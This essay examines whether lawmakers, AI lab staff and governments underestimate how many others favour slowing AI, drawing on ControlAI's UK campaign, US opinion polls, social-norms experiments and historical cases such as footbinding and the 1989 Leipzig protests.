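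In this story, it was the advocates who misjudged someone. The official may have had an accurate idea of what other politicians thought, or none at all. Another of Soares's observations is more relevant to how politicians see one another. Some members of Congress privately praised the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of superintelligence, but by the summer of 2025 none would endorse it publicly. If they didn't know about one another's praise, each could have felt alone. They might also have praised the book only to be polite, or have shared his fear but rejected the ban he wants.

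Before Soares published his account, some people had told him that elected officials probably just say what they think their supporters want to hear. After he published it, an AI safety researcher replied that the dinner showed which concerns appeal to politicians, not that bluntness persuades them. The researcher thought officials in Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares agreed that this had some effect but said congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023.

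The two sides had also drawn opposite lessons from the governor's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, though the veto doesn't show which side was right. One of the bill's drafters concluded that a slightly weaker version might have survived. Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger, because people who believed that everyone might die would be unlikely to settle for annual safety reports.

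Private conversations are weak evidence, and here they are biased mostly towards finding hidden agreement. An official who accepts a dinner invitation from people worried about AI is probably more interested in the subject than most officials. Guests are also more likely to repeat an alarming confession than to mention that a senator changed the subject. Soares could not share the details of most of these meetings, so outsiders cannot tell how many were disappointing.

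Public statements at least let colleagues learn what an official thinks. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat*, a page on the website for Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects more than a dozen of them. In one, a politician says that the race to be first in AI may be a race to be the first to lose control. The page is meant to show that politicians are taking the threat seriously, so it includes nobody who dismissed the danger. Still, it shows that by 2025 a worried member of Congress could have found worried colleagues in both parties by reading committee hearing records.

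### Counting supporters in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, briefs British politicians one at a time, then asks them to add their names to a short public statement. The statement cites expert warnings that AI could cause human extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The group says it aims to make the problem common knowledge.

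When ControlAI first showed the text of its statement to a number of MPs and parliamentary staff, they all said that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, over 100 politicians had signed it, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Of the evidence about legislators, this mistaken prediction about colleagues comes closest to showing premise 2, that worried people underestimate how many others are worried.

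It still falls well short of pluralistic ignorance. The prediction of failure came from a handful of people, and García Martínez does not say whether they were worried themselves. Many of the politicians who later signed had barely heard of the issue before their briefing. The campaign may therefore have created most of the agreement by persuading people, in which case those who predicted failure had not misread their colleagues' existing opinions. Supporters also remain a small minority. In early May 2026 there were 125, including 93 of the more than 1,400 members of the House of Commons and House of Lords, or about 6%. The other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

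*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza, reports that 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Politicians who agree to a meeting are likely to be more sympathetic, so this rate can't be extended to all of Parliament. The post also has an obvious bias, which its writers acknowledge, because they belong to a community that works with ControlAI and recommend that people give the group more money. The count of signatories, however, probably understates support, since it leaves out politicians who agree but prefer not to say so and those who agree but haven't been asked.

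According to García Martínez, the campaign's first ten signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters saw a risk in taking a stance. The total then rose steadily to 40 or 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and each new signature took less effort. We would expect this if politicians have participation thresholds. But constituents were also writing to their MPs more often, sexualised deepfakes had become a political issue, and ControlAI's staff had improved their explanations with practice.

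The totals don't show support accelerating. The campaign took about a year to pass 100 supporters, in December 2025, and gained roughly 25 more in the next five months. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125". The published totals may have lagged behind actual support, or ControlAI may have turned to something more demanding.

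ControlAI drafted a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, although Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills very rarely become law. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reported a similar push in the United States.

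People can support the original statement without wanting to slow AI in general. Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards something they admitted could threaten humanity's existence. She also complained that Britain was being left behind in AI development and called for serious investment in British AI.

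In the United States, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices by the spring of 2026. If it also asked each person before the briefing how many colleagues they expected to sign, it could find out whether they underestimate their colleagues' willingness to do so.

### Officials who reject restraint

Burnham's government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Ministers might privately disagree, but nothing suggests that they do. People looking for hidden agreement can easily make the mistake of assuming that every supporter of restraint is sincere and that every opponent secretly supports it but is afraid to say so.

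Several senior American officials have opposed restraint openly and consistently. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Senator Ted Cruz argued that regulation would put the United States behind China and called for an end to "artificial roadblocks". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because of China. These men have reasons that do not depend on misjudging what their colleagues think, including faith in markets, doubts about the danger and fear of China.

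Some of their reasons are more fixed than others. A senator who thinks the danger is science fiction would oppose a slowdown even if every other country agreed to one. An official who opposes it only because of China might change position if China were verifiably bound to slow down too, so the disagreement depends partly on beliefs about what others will do. Vance may belong to the second group. In May 2025, after he had read a scenario in which AI escapes human control, an interviewer asked him whether the American government would be capable of pausing. He said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

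Politicians can also pretend to favour restraint more than they do. An MP whose constituents keep emailing about extinction may sign a statement to satisfy them, knowing the government will ignore it. A confidential survey of legislators would have to allow for both kinds of insincerity.

### What voters want and what they expect

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted that autumn. Of those surveyed, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until somebody proved it safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible, yet about half expected it to arrive quickly and with minimal safeguards.

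Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the full results for two levels of AI. For "expert-level" AI, which matches skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, 75% of respondents thought companies would develop it in one way or another, and 15% thought something would prevent it. For "superhuman" AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. Among respondents who knew most about what AI could already do, 86% expected expert-level AI to be developed, compared with 59% of those who knew least.

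Many Americans expect a future they do not want. This looks like fatalism, but it is not evidence of pluralistic ignorance, because the survey measured what people expected to happen, not what they thought other Americans wanted. A respondent could know that three quarters of the country agreed with her and still expect the companies to get their way. Carla, the hypothetical employee who thinks speaking up is useless while rival labs carry on, would give the same answers.

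The exact levels of support should also be treated with some caution, because the institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence and respondents could support several approaches at once. Regulation "like software" was among the three most popular approaches, alongside the much stricter regulation "like pharmaceuticals". Someone who supported all of them would count towards the 73%, but might be satisfied with rules that did not slow anything down.

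A university research centre with no such campaign found a similar demand for regulation. In February and March 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said "too little". Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said so. The overall share was 68% in June and July, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but the rise is small enough to be chance.

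Respondents who answered "too little" in the Annenberg surveys could have been thinking of privacy, jobs or children's safety as easily as the speed of the race. The surveys therefore show that most voters would probably support a politician who proposed some new rule on AI, but they do not show that voters would accept the drawbacks of a long pause.

### Do legislators know what voters want?

Politicians often misjudge their constituents' opinions. In a study published in 2018, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared 3,765 American politicians' estimates of opinion in their districts with what people there thought. Across nine issues, politicians in both parties tended to overestimate how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the largest errors. One possible reason is that the citizens who contact politicians are not typical of the district.

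A year later, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes published a survey of about a hundred senior congressional staff. These aides also misjudged what constituents wanted on issues such as background checks for gun buyers and limits on carbon dioxide. They tended to assume that constituents agreed with them. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for information were less accurate.

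There seems to be no equivalent study of AI, though one would be simple to do. Researchers could ask legislators what share of their constituents think the government has done too little to regulate AI, then compare the answers with polling in the same districts. The older studies make it plausible that legislators misjudge their constituents' views on AI, but don't establish by how much or even in which direction. Republican and Democratic voters differ less over AI than over guns or carbon emissions, so a tendency to overestimate how conservative constituents are might produce only a small error.

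The pattern of lobbying suggests that politicians would underestimate voters' support for regulation. According to lgonza's post, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with British ministers from late 2024 to the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the ministry responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. These meetings could mislead ministers if they judge public opinion in the same way as the aides Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues studied. Ordinary MPs may face the opposite bias. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and an MP who judged her constituents' views by her inbox might overestimate their concern about superintelligence.

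A legislator who learns that more of her constituents want AI regulation than she thought may not change her vote. Voters can favour regulation by two to one and still choose candidates based on inflation or immigration. In that case, she would be right to think she can ignore AI without losing her seat.

### Washington and Beijing

If the United States and China are in an assurance game, a mistaken belief that the other would not hold back could keep both racing. American polls cover many views about China, but not whether Americans expect it to hold back. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. On a scale up to 10, 72% rated the importance of the United States being the world leader in AI at 6 or higher, and the same share rated their concern if China led at 6 or higher. Yet when respondents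 chose whom they would trust most to manage very capable AI systems, the most common answers after "none of the above" were partnerships, either between several countries or between government and business.

People who cared more about American leadership were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership over "none of the above". They were more likely to choose every other kind of manager too, so this may mean only that they had stronger opinions. Still, it is evidence against the idea that wanting to beat China is incompatible with wanting international control. American officials could be wrong to assume that patriotic voters would reject any joint arrangement. Respondents were not asked whether they thought China would comply with such an arrangement.

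If anyone has confidentially asked officials in Washington and Beijing how likely the other side would be to join a verified slowdown, the answers have not entered the public debate. The same is true of comparable surveys of experts or citizens in the two countries. Without these answers, nobody can calculate a perception gap between the two governments. Claims that they tragically misunderstand each other therefore go as far beyond the evidence as Bessent's certainty that China won't pause.

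The remaining evidence is mostly public statements, which are hard to interpret because each government knows the other is listening. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car and said that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes are under control. An American optimist might take this as an offer of restraint, while a pessimist could answer that good brakes let a driver go faster, or that a country that is behind has good reason to urge the leader to be cautious. American statements are just as ambiguous to Chinese analysts, who cannot tell whether a US official who says China will never slow down is making a sincere forecast or arguing against American regulation.

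China's actions led Rendall and colleagues to doubt that it was racing to superintelligence. But a country that isn't racing now might start if its rival paused and gave it a chance to take the lead, so its present behaviour is only a partial guide to how it would respond to a pause.

A survey of Chinese researchers and citizens would help less than a similar one in the United States. American legislators answer to voters, and hundreds of them would have a say in a law to slow AI. In China, a small group of leaders would decide, and they could overrule a majority of experts whether or not those experts favored slowing down. Correcting an American official's estimate of what China would agree to would require evidence about those leaders, such as what their negotiators offered in private and which inspections they were willing to accept.

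## Experiments that tell people what others think

Correcting people's beliefs about what others think matters to the AI race only if it changes how they act. Premise 3, that misjudging others keeps worried people from acting, implies that it would. Researchers have tested similar claims about women's employment, climate change and student drinking by telling people how many others share a view.

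### Saudi husbands and their neighbours

In Saudi Arabia, husbands usually have the final word on whether their wives take a job. In October 2017, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh (*Misperceived Social Norms*, 2020). The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and the average man knew 15 of the others in his group. Each man answered anonymously on his phone whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others had agreed. The closest guess won $20. 87% of the men agreed, but the average guess was 63%.

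Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, but it does not meet the strict definition. Half the men guessed 67% or more, so most knew they were in the majority and underestimated only its size.

A random half of the men then saw on their phones a chart of their own group's answers. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches Saudi women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done since, and got usable answers from 381.

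| | Not shown the chart | Shown the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Signed his wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife employed outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

The difference in employment could be due to chance. The differences in applications and interviews probably are not, but they come from few people. In one group, 31 wives applied and 11 had interviews, compared with 11 and 2 in the other. The interviewers also relied entirely on what the husbands told them. Bursztyn and colleagues could not tell how much of the later difference came from changed beliefs and how much from more wives having access to the job service.

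The immediate results fit the idea that the chart worked by correcting a mistake. Among men who had not overestimated support, sign-ups rose from 21% to 34%. Among those who had, sign-ups fell from 31% to 28%, but both this fall and the difference between the two groups' responses could be due to chance. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated the same effect when they counted only men who already supported women's right to work, who needed to be persuaded only about their neighbours' views.

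The men could have overstated their support to seem modern. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 married men across the country and gave half of them a way to answer without revealing their individual views. Estimated support was 80% with this method and 82% with the direct question.

In a second experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The company told a randomly chosen group that 82% of young married men thought women should be allowed to work outside the home. About 33% of the informed women chose the malls, compared with 18% of the others. Many did not turn up, but 26% of the informed women worked in the malls, compared with 15% of the others.

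These experiments revealed fairly narrow agreement. A man can think women should be allowed to work and still think that doing so harms their families. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey at King Saud University in Riyadh, reports that students also underestimated support for women's employment, but that the pattern was markedly different for questions about its effects on the family.

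### How large is the climate gap?

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 American adults to estimate national support for four climate policies. Polls from the same year put actual support at 66% to 80%, but the average estimates were 37% to 43%. Even Democrats, who favour these policies more than other Americans, gave average estimates below 50%. A tendency to guess too close to 50% cannot explain average estimates below 50% when actual support is above it, so this result is much closer to strict pluralistic ignorance than the Saudi men's guesses about their own groups.

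People elsewhere similarly misjudge others' willingness to pay. In a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought only 43% of others would, Powdthavee and Geiger report in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026). Expertise does not seem to prevent the error, since delegates to the United Nations Environment Assembly underestimated global support about as much as the general public did, according to Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds*.

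The gap between actual and perceived support can vary greatly between surveys. Sparkman and colleagues found that Americans guessed 37% support for a carbon tax that 67% favoured. Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite, in *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, asked about almost the same tax in March 2024 and found 66% support and an average guess of 61%. Sparkman and colleagues used a nationally representative panel, while Galdikiene and colleagues recruited only Democrats and Republicans from an online research site. Opinion may also have changed between the surveys. A survey at one frontier lab would therefore be a poor guide to the gap at another, or at the same lab two years later.

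### Does correcting it change what people do?

In *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues distinguish three ways learning about public opinion might affect people. It might free them to act on a view they already hold, because they no longer fear disapproval. It might convince them that acting is worthwhile, because enough others will join in. Or it might change their own view, because they take other people's agreement as evidence. The Saudi results mostly fit the first explanation, but the climate results are harder to interpret.

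The most encouraging of these experiments is in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (2024), by Andre, Boneva and colleagues, whose work inspired the 125-country survey. In 2021, they asked 6,000 American adults to guess how many Americans try to fight global warming and how many think people should try. The average guesses were about 10 and 17 points too low. The participants were then split at random into three groups. One learned that 62% of Americans try, another learned that 79% think people should, and the third received no information. Each participant then divided $450 between themselves and a charity that offsets carbon emissions. The first figure raised the average donation by $12 (about 5%) and the second by $16 (about 6%). Both also raised support for climate policies. But Galdikiene and colleagues note that the information had no significant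 effect on people's stated willingness to engage in political activism.

Only 25 participants, chosen at random, had their decisions carried out, so someone who chose to give an extra $16 could also expect to lose only a few cents.

The information had larger effects on sceptics. The 62% figure raised donations by $39 among people who did not believe that humans cause climate change, but had no clear effect on people who did. If people had been holding back because they didn't know others agreed with them, those who already wanted climate action should have responded at least as strongly as the sceptics. The sceptics seem instead to have changed their minds or conformed to what they now saw as the majority view.

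Galdikiene and colleagues told about half of 1,587 participants that 66% of voters supported a carbon tax. Every participant then divided $10 between themselves and an organisation that lobbies for the tax. The informed group gave an average of $1.97 and the others $2.19, a difference that could be due to chance. Learning the figure did not increase donations from people who had underestimated support, but it reduced donations from those who had overestimated it. Galdikiene and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to cut a donation than to raise one, and that they don't want to pay more than their share when support is lower than they expected.

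The same information did make people more willing to act in front of others. Participants named the lowest payment they would accept to discuss climate policy with a fellow supporter of their party in a five-minute video call, and the informed group asked for less. This is weak evidence that they would act, though. The researchers chose one pair to hold a call, and both people confirmed, but neither turned up.

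Kevin Tiede and colleagues compared what people say they will do with what they actually do, surveying more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States, as Milligan reports in *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (2026). In one survey, 37% of participants said they were willing to donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when given the chance. On average, participants guessed that 34% were willing, which was nearly right, and that 23% had donated, which was far too high.

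In two further surveys, Tiede and colleagues told one group that 68% of people were willing to donate, told another that 4% had donated, and told a third nothing. The 68% figure increased people's stated willingness to donate, but neither figure clearly affected actual donations. So few people donated that a small effect would have been hard to detect, and Tiede conceded that more people might have donated with more time and a choice of charity. In a statement from the University of Erfurt, he suggested that making climate-friendly behaviour easier may now matter more than convincing people.

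Barnfield and colleagues tested whether the effects last. In September 2021 they showed half of 2,801 Germans a page of poll results reporting strong support for climate action. Two weeks later, this group's estimates of public support for climate action and three specific policies were 2 to 3 percentage points higher than the other group's. The page also made people slightly more likely to expect parliament to pass climate laws, but this effect disappeared within two weeks. The page had no significant effect on people's own opinions or on their plans to fly less, use public transport or switch to renewable energy.

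This result is only weak evidence against correcting misperceptions, because the Germans had few to correct. For four of the five statements, the median guess was higher than the share of respondents who agreed. The poll results might also have misled people, because some came from questions with milder wording. For example, the page showed 73% support for taxing aviation fuel, but only 60% of the respondents who had not seen the page agreed that the government should impose such a tax.

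### Campaigns against heavy drinking

American colleges were among the first to try this approach on a large scale. After studies such as Prentice and Miller's at Princeton, many ran campaigns telling students that their peers drank less, or approved of drinking less, than the students assumed. In 2003, Henry Wechsler and colleagues compared colleges with and without such campaigns and found that drinking had not fallen at the colleges that ran them. Galdikiene and colleagues list this evaluation among studies suggesting that such messages can backfire.

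Telling people the average can backfire, because those below it may move up towards it. When Schultz and colleagues told households how their electricity use compared with their neighbours', those using more cut back, but those using less began to use more. A student who hardly drinks could likewise drink more after seeing a poster about how much the typical student drinks.

The evidence from other health campaigns is also discouraging. Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, pooled 89 randomised trials involving 85,759 participants. The messages improved health behaviour by about 0.1 standard deviations, a small effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted for publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than unsuccessful ones. The results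 did not differ significantly between areas of health or types of message.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that few of the trials checked whether the messages had changed what people believed about others. A campaign could therefore have failed because students ignored the posters or didn't believe them. The Saudi men, by contrast, saw the answers of people they had just sat with. In a statement from the University of Innsbruck, Flecke said that some of the interventions had worked, and asked whether success depends on how visible a campaign is and how often people see it. She still advised policymakers not to count on such messages.

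### When a correction works

Powdthavee and Geiger describe the evidence on correcting misperceptions of others' climate views as mixed, but say corrections tend to work best where the misperceptions are large. The experiments above mostly fit this pattern. The Saudi men's guesses were 24 points too low on average, those of Galdikiene and colleagues' participants were 5 points too low, and the Germans' were roughly right. But the college campaigns achieved little even though students at many colleges greatly overestimated how much their peers approved of drinking.

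The cost of acting also matters. Signing up for the job service cost a Saudi husband a $5 gift card, and the extra climate donations in the American experiment cost almost nothing on average. When Tiede and colleagues asked for 1% of household income, hardly anyone paid. Job applications also rose, even though applying takes more effort than most of these acts. This is probably because many of the women wanted the work and their families wanted the income, so fear of disapproval was one of the few obstacles. Information about the neighbours could remove that fear, but people asked for a climate donation would still have to give up the money.

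Another difference is whether people need others' approval or others' action. A Saudi wife earns the same wage whether or not the woman next door works, so her husband only needs to know that the neighbours won't think less of him. But a carbon tax needs enough votes, and one person's cut in emissions hardly affects the climate. In these cases people need to expect others to act, and learning that others approve may not persuade them. Talking to peers requires little more than their approval, and Barnfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which American students were more willing to discuss climate change after researchers led them to believe that their peers shared their views.

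None of these experiments tested whether a correction works better when people know that others have received it too. The Saudi men saw the chart privately, and half of each group saw nothing. Private information was enough for a decision that depended mainly on approval, though a man might have worried even less if he had known that his neighbours had also learned how many of them agreed. It may not be enough for an act that needs many participants. In the earlier example of the lab letter, a private email might have failed where an announcement to the whole staff worked. The weak results of private corrections therefore leave open whether public ones would do better. Madalina Vlasceanu, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in Tiede's work, told Milligan that people may need to experience for themselves that a view is widely shared. She also suggested that visible acts such as protesting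 might influence others more than private ones such as donating.

### An employee signing a letter

None of these researchers studied AI companies, so applying their results to frontier labs requires inference. A worried employee who is considering signing a letter is in some ways like the Saudi husbands. Signing takes a minute, she already agrees with it, and she may hesitate mainly because of what her colleagues would think. If she greatly underestimates how many of them agree with her, seeing an accurate survey of her lab could plausibly change her decision.

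The comparison is closest when the letter is mild and her employer has endorsed it. A survey would not protect her if she signed a call to stop training new models and her manager objected. Unlike the husbands, she also needs others to act, so she would want to know that her colleagues had seen the survey too.

The survey would also have to ask about the letter itself. The Saudi question was about almost exactly the decision the men then faced, whereas many people who said they would give money for the climate gave none. In the earlier example, 60 employees say they would sign if they expected 40 signatures, so at least two thirds of them must follow through for the letter to reach 40. If they did so as rarely as the people who told Tiede and colleagues they would donate to WWF, only six or seven would sign. The real figure would probably be much higher, since signing is a much smaller sacrifice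 than giving up 1% of a household's income, but the organisers could not assume that all 60 would sign.

A survey could also discourage some people. An employee who saw more than a thousand names on the July statement might have concluded that nearly everyone at her lab was worried. If she then learned that only 40% were, she might withdraw from the next effort, just as the overestimators in Galdikiene and colleagues' study cut their donations.

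### A company delaying a model

A company that delays a model is much less like the Saudi husbands, because a delay is expensive and its rivals' approval helps it little unless they delay too. The experiments therefore offer little reason to think that a survey alone would make a company pause.

These experiments offer somewhat more reason to think that a survey could increase support for negotiations. Barnfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement with China after learning that 98% of Chinese people believed global warming was happening. Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting an agreement, and its terms would bind both countries. Similarly, executives or officials who learned that their rivals also wanted a common limit might be more willing to propose talks, even if they would not slow down first.

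A correction might also be too small to change what labs do. Months after the Riyadh experiment, men who had seen the chart guessed that 57% of their neighbours supported women's right to work, compared with 44% among men who had not seen it. In the earlier assurance game, a lab holds back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. A 13-point rise would change the choice of a lab that started at 40%, but not one that started at 30%. Even this comparison may overstate the effect, since rivals who want to slow down may not do so.

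## Historical cases in which hidden agreement came into the open

The experiments that corrected people's beliefs about one another mostly involved small decisions, such as giving up a gift card or making a donation. The stakes were much higher in the historical cases, where people abandoned an old custom, brought down a government or postponed their own research. But these cases were not randomized, and several things usually changed at once, so it is harder to tell what caused the outcome. Asking the same questions of each case makes them easier to compare: what people privately wanted, what they thought others wanted, what made their agreement public, and what else could explain the outcome. The second question is usually the hardest to answer, because hardly anyone at the time asked people what they thought others believed.

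### Footbinding in China

For about a thousand years, Chinese families bound their daughters' feet. When a girl was about six to eight, her family bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly bandaged day and night, until it was a pointed stump about four inches long. Perhaps one girl in ten died, and most of the others grew up largely housebound. In 1835, between 50% and 80% of women had bound feet, depending on the region. Yet the custom mostly ended within a generation. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, set out to explain why.

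In his account, the marriage market made footbinding a self-enforcing convention. Parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet, so a family that gave up the custom alone risked leaving its daughter unmarried. Some parents privately objected. The missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought the practice useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry properly. Others believed that bound feet were beautiful or healthy, and nobody counted how many people held either view.

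Footbinding is a doubtful example of pluralistic ignorance, but a good example of people trapped by accurate expectations. Parents who objected to the custom may have been right about what other families wanted. If other families really did insist on bound feet, a mother who expected this was correct, and learning that her neighbours also disliked the custom would not have helped her daughter marry. She was more like Carla, the hypothetical employee who knows her colleagues are worried but expects rival labs to carry on, than Ana, who wrongly thinks her colleagues are calm.

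A public pledge gave families a way out. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The missionaries took the idea from American campaigners against alcohol, who asked people to pledge to abstain. The added promise about sons was important because it meant that each family that joined brought future husbands as well as future brides. Once enough families had joined, their children could marry one another, and members were better off with natural feet even if everyone else kept binding. A family that broke its public promise would also have damaged its honour. In 1895, Western women founded a national society in Shanghai aimed at the non-Christian elite. A Chinese society set up its headquarters there two years later and eventually had 300,000 members.

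Footbinding ended quickly in the places where it ended. For Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing, Mackie gives the share with bound feet as 99% in 1889, 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. These figures must describe successive generations of girls, because adult women could not simply undo the binding. Nearly all of the change happened in the twenty years after 1899. Mackie's theory predicts such a sudden end, since families that are waiting for one another will all switch at about the same time.

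The pledges were not the only possible cause. After the 1911 revolution, China's new government banned footbinding in 1912, though the Manchu emperors had issued edicts against it in 1665 and 1847 without success. General modernisation is another possible cause, but Mackie points out that other changes in Chinese marriage came later and more gradually. In one survey of city dwellers, parents had still chosen the partner in 54% of marriages between 1900 and 1938.

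Hill Gates raised a more serious objection, based on unpublished survey data that she sent Mackie shortly before his article went to press. Her respondents almost never recalled hearing propaganda against footbinding. She thought the custom declined because cheap factory goods replaced the cloth that girls with bound feet had made at home. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite. According to the encyclopedia article *Bound feet*, Shepherd later found no connection between handicraft industries and the share of women with bound feet in Hebei, the province that includes Tinghsien. This weakens Gates's explanation there but does not show that pledges were the cause. Even 300,000 members were fewer than one in a thousand of China's roughly 400 million people, so the societies could have ended the custom only if millions of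 families copied the members without joining.

### The same theory tested in Sudan

Mackie thought that similar pledges could end female genital cutting, which was also a condition of marriage in parts of Africa. He cited a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students. Of the women, 60% wanted to abolish the practice, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least 26% planned it despite wanting it abolished. In 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had independently come up with the pledge and that it was spreading from village to village. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that use the same logic. In these programmes, many families in a community typically declare together at a public festival that they have stopped.

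Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested the theory behind these programmes. Suppose that a successful marriage is worth b to a family, that cutting a daughter does harm worth c, and that a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. If a share p of families cut, a family that cuts can expect pb − c, and one that does not can expect (1 − p)b. Cutting is the better choice only when p is above (b + c)/(2b). With b = 10 and c = 2, this tipping point is 60%. If more than 60% of families cut, eventually all will, and if fewer do, eventually none will. The theory therefore predicts that in each community either nearly every family cuts or hardly any does.

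Parents may not tell the truth about a practice that officials condemn, so the researchers looked for other evidence. The manuscript *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* describes their method. In the Sudanese state of Gezira, families who have their daughters cut usually do so in the summer before the girls start school or earlier, and they put henna on the girls' feet at the time. In 2013, photographers took pictures of new pupils' feet in 45 communities, while doctors asked the girls whether and when they had been cut. The data covered about 2,300 girls. The estimated cutting rate was 100% in one community and spread between 0% and 100% in the other 44, with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that did not. Families who cut their daughters often had next-door neighbors who didn't.

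Efferson and colleagues also considered whether each community contained two groups of intermarrying families, one that cut and one that did not. They measured how readily 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two groups with opposite norms should have produced scores that clustered around two values, but the scores clustered around one.

This is good evidence that families in Gezira were not all caught in the trap Mackie described, although data from a single summer cannot rule out that many communities were in the middle of a change. In a University of Zurich statement, the researchers warned that a public declaration might attract only the families already inclined to stop and have little effect on the rest. Efferson told the journalist Dewedar that the team had not tested any programmes, so it could not say which worked better. Kudo,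 who compared Burkina Faso with Mali, suspects that cutting declined in Burkina Faso because people's preferences changed. If so, persuading people that the practice is harmful would do more than showing them that others agree.

Mackie's theory may still be right about China, since footbinding in Tinghsien fell from nearly 100% to zero, as the theory predicts. But the Sudanese results show how easily an observer can mistake a practice that many people value for one that everybody is waiting to give up. Someone who assumes that AI developers are only waiting for one another to stop could make the same mistake.

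### Leipzig, autumn 1989

In June 1953, half a million East Germans revolted against their communist government, which survived because Soviet troops put the revolt down. According to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997), the country then had no mass demonstrations for 36 years. In 1989, the people of Leipzig marched on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December. The first march drew about 5,000 people (Museum in der Runden Ecke, *September 25, 1989*), the second up to 20,000 (*October 2, 1989*) and the third 70,000 (*October 9, 1989*). Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, in a city of little more than half a million, and the Berlin Wall opened three days later.

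Tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1989, so many were plainly discontented. What they believed about one another is less clear. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Timur Kuran argued that by hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans misled everyone, themselves included, about the chance of a successful uprising. But people could also have known that their neighbours were unhappy and stayed at home because they remembered how the 1953 uprising was crushed. Kramer wrote in *The Demise of the Soviet Bloc* that popular opposition had long been intense almost everywhere in Eastern Europe. Pollsters did survey opinion, sometimes anonymously, but in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann doubted that the results affected the revolution, because most of the public did not know about them.

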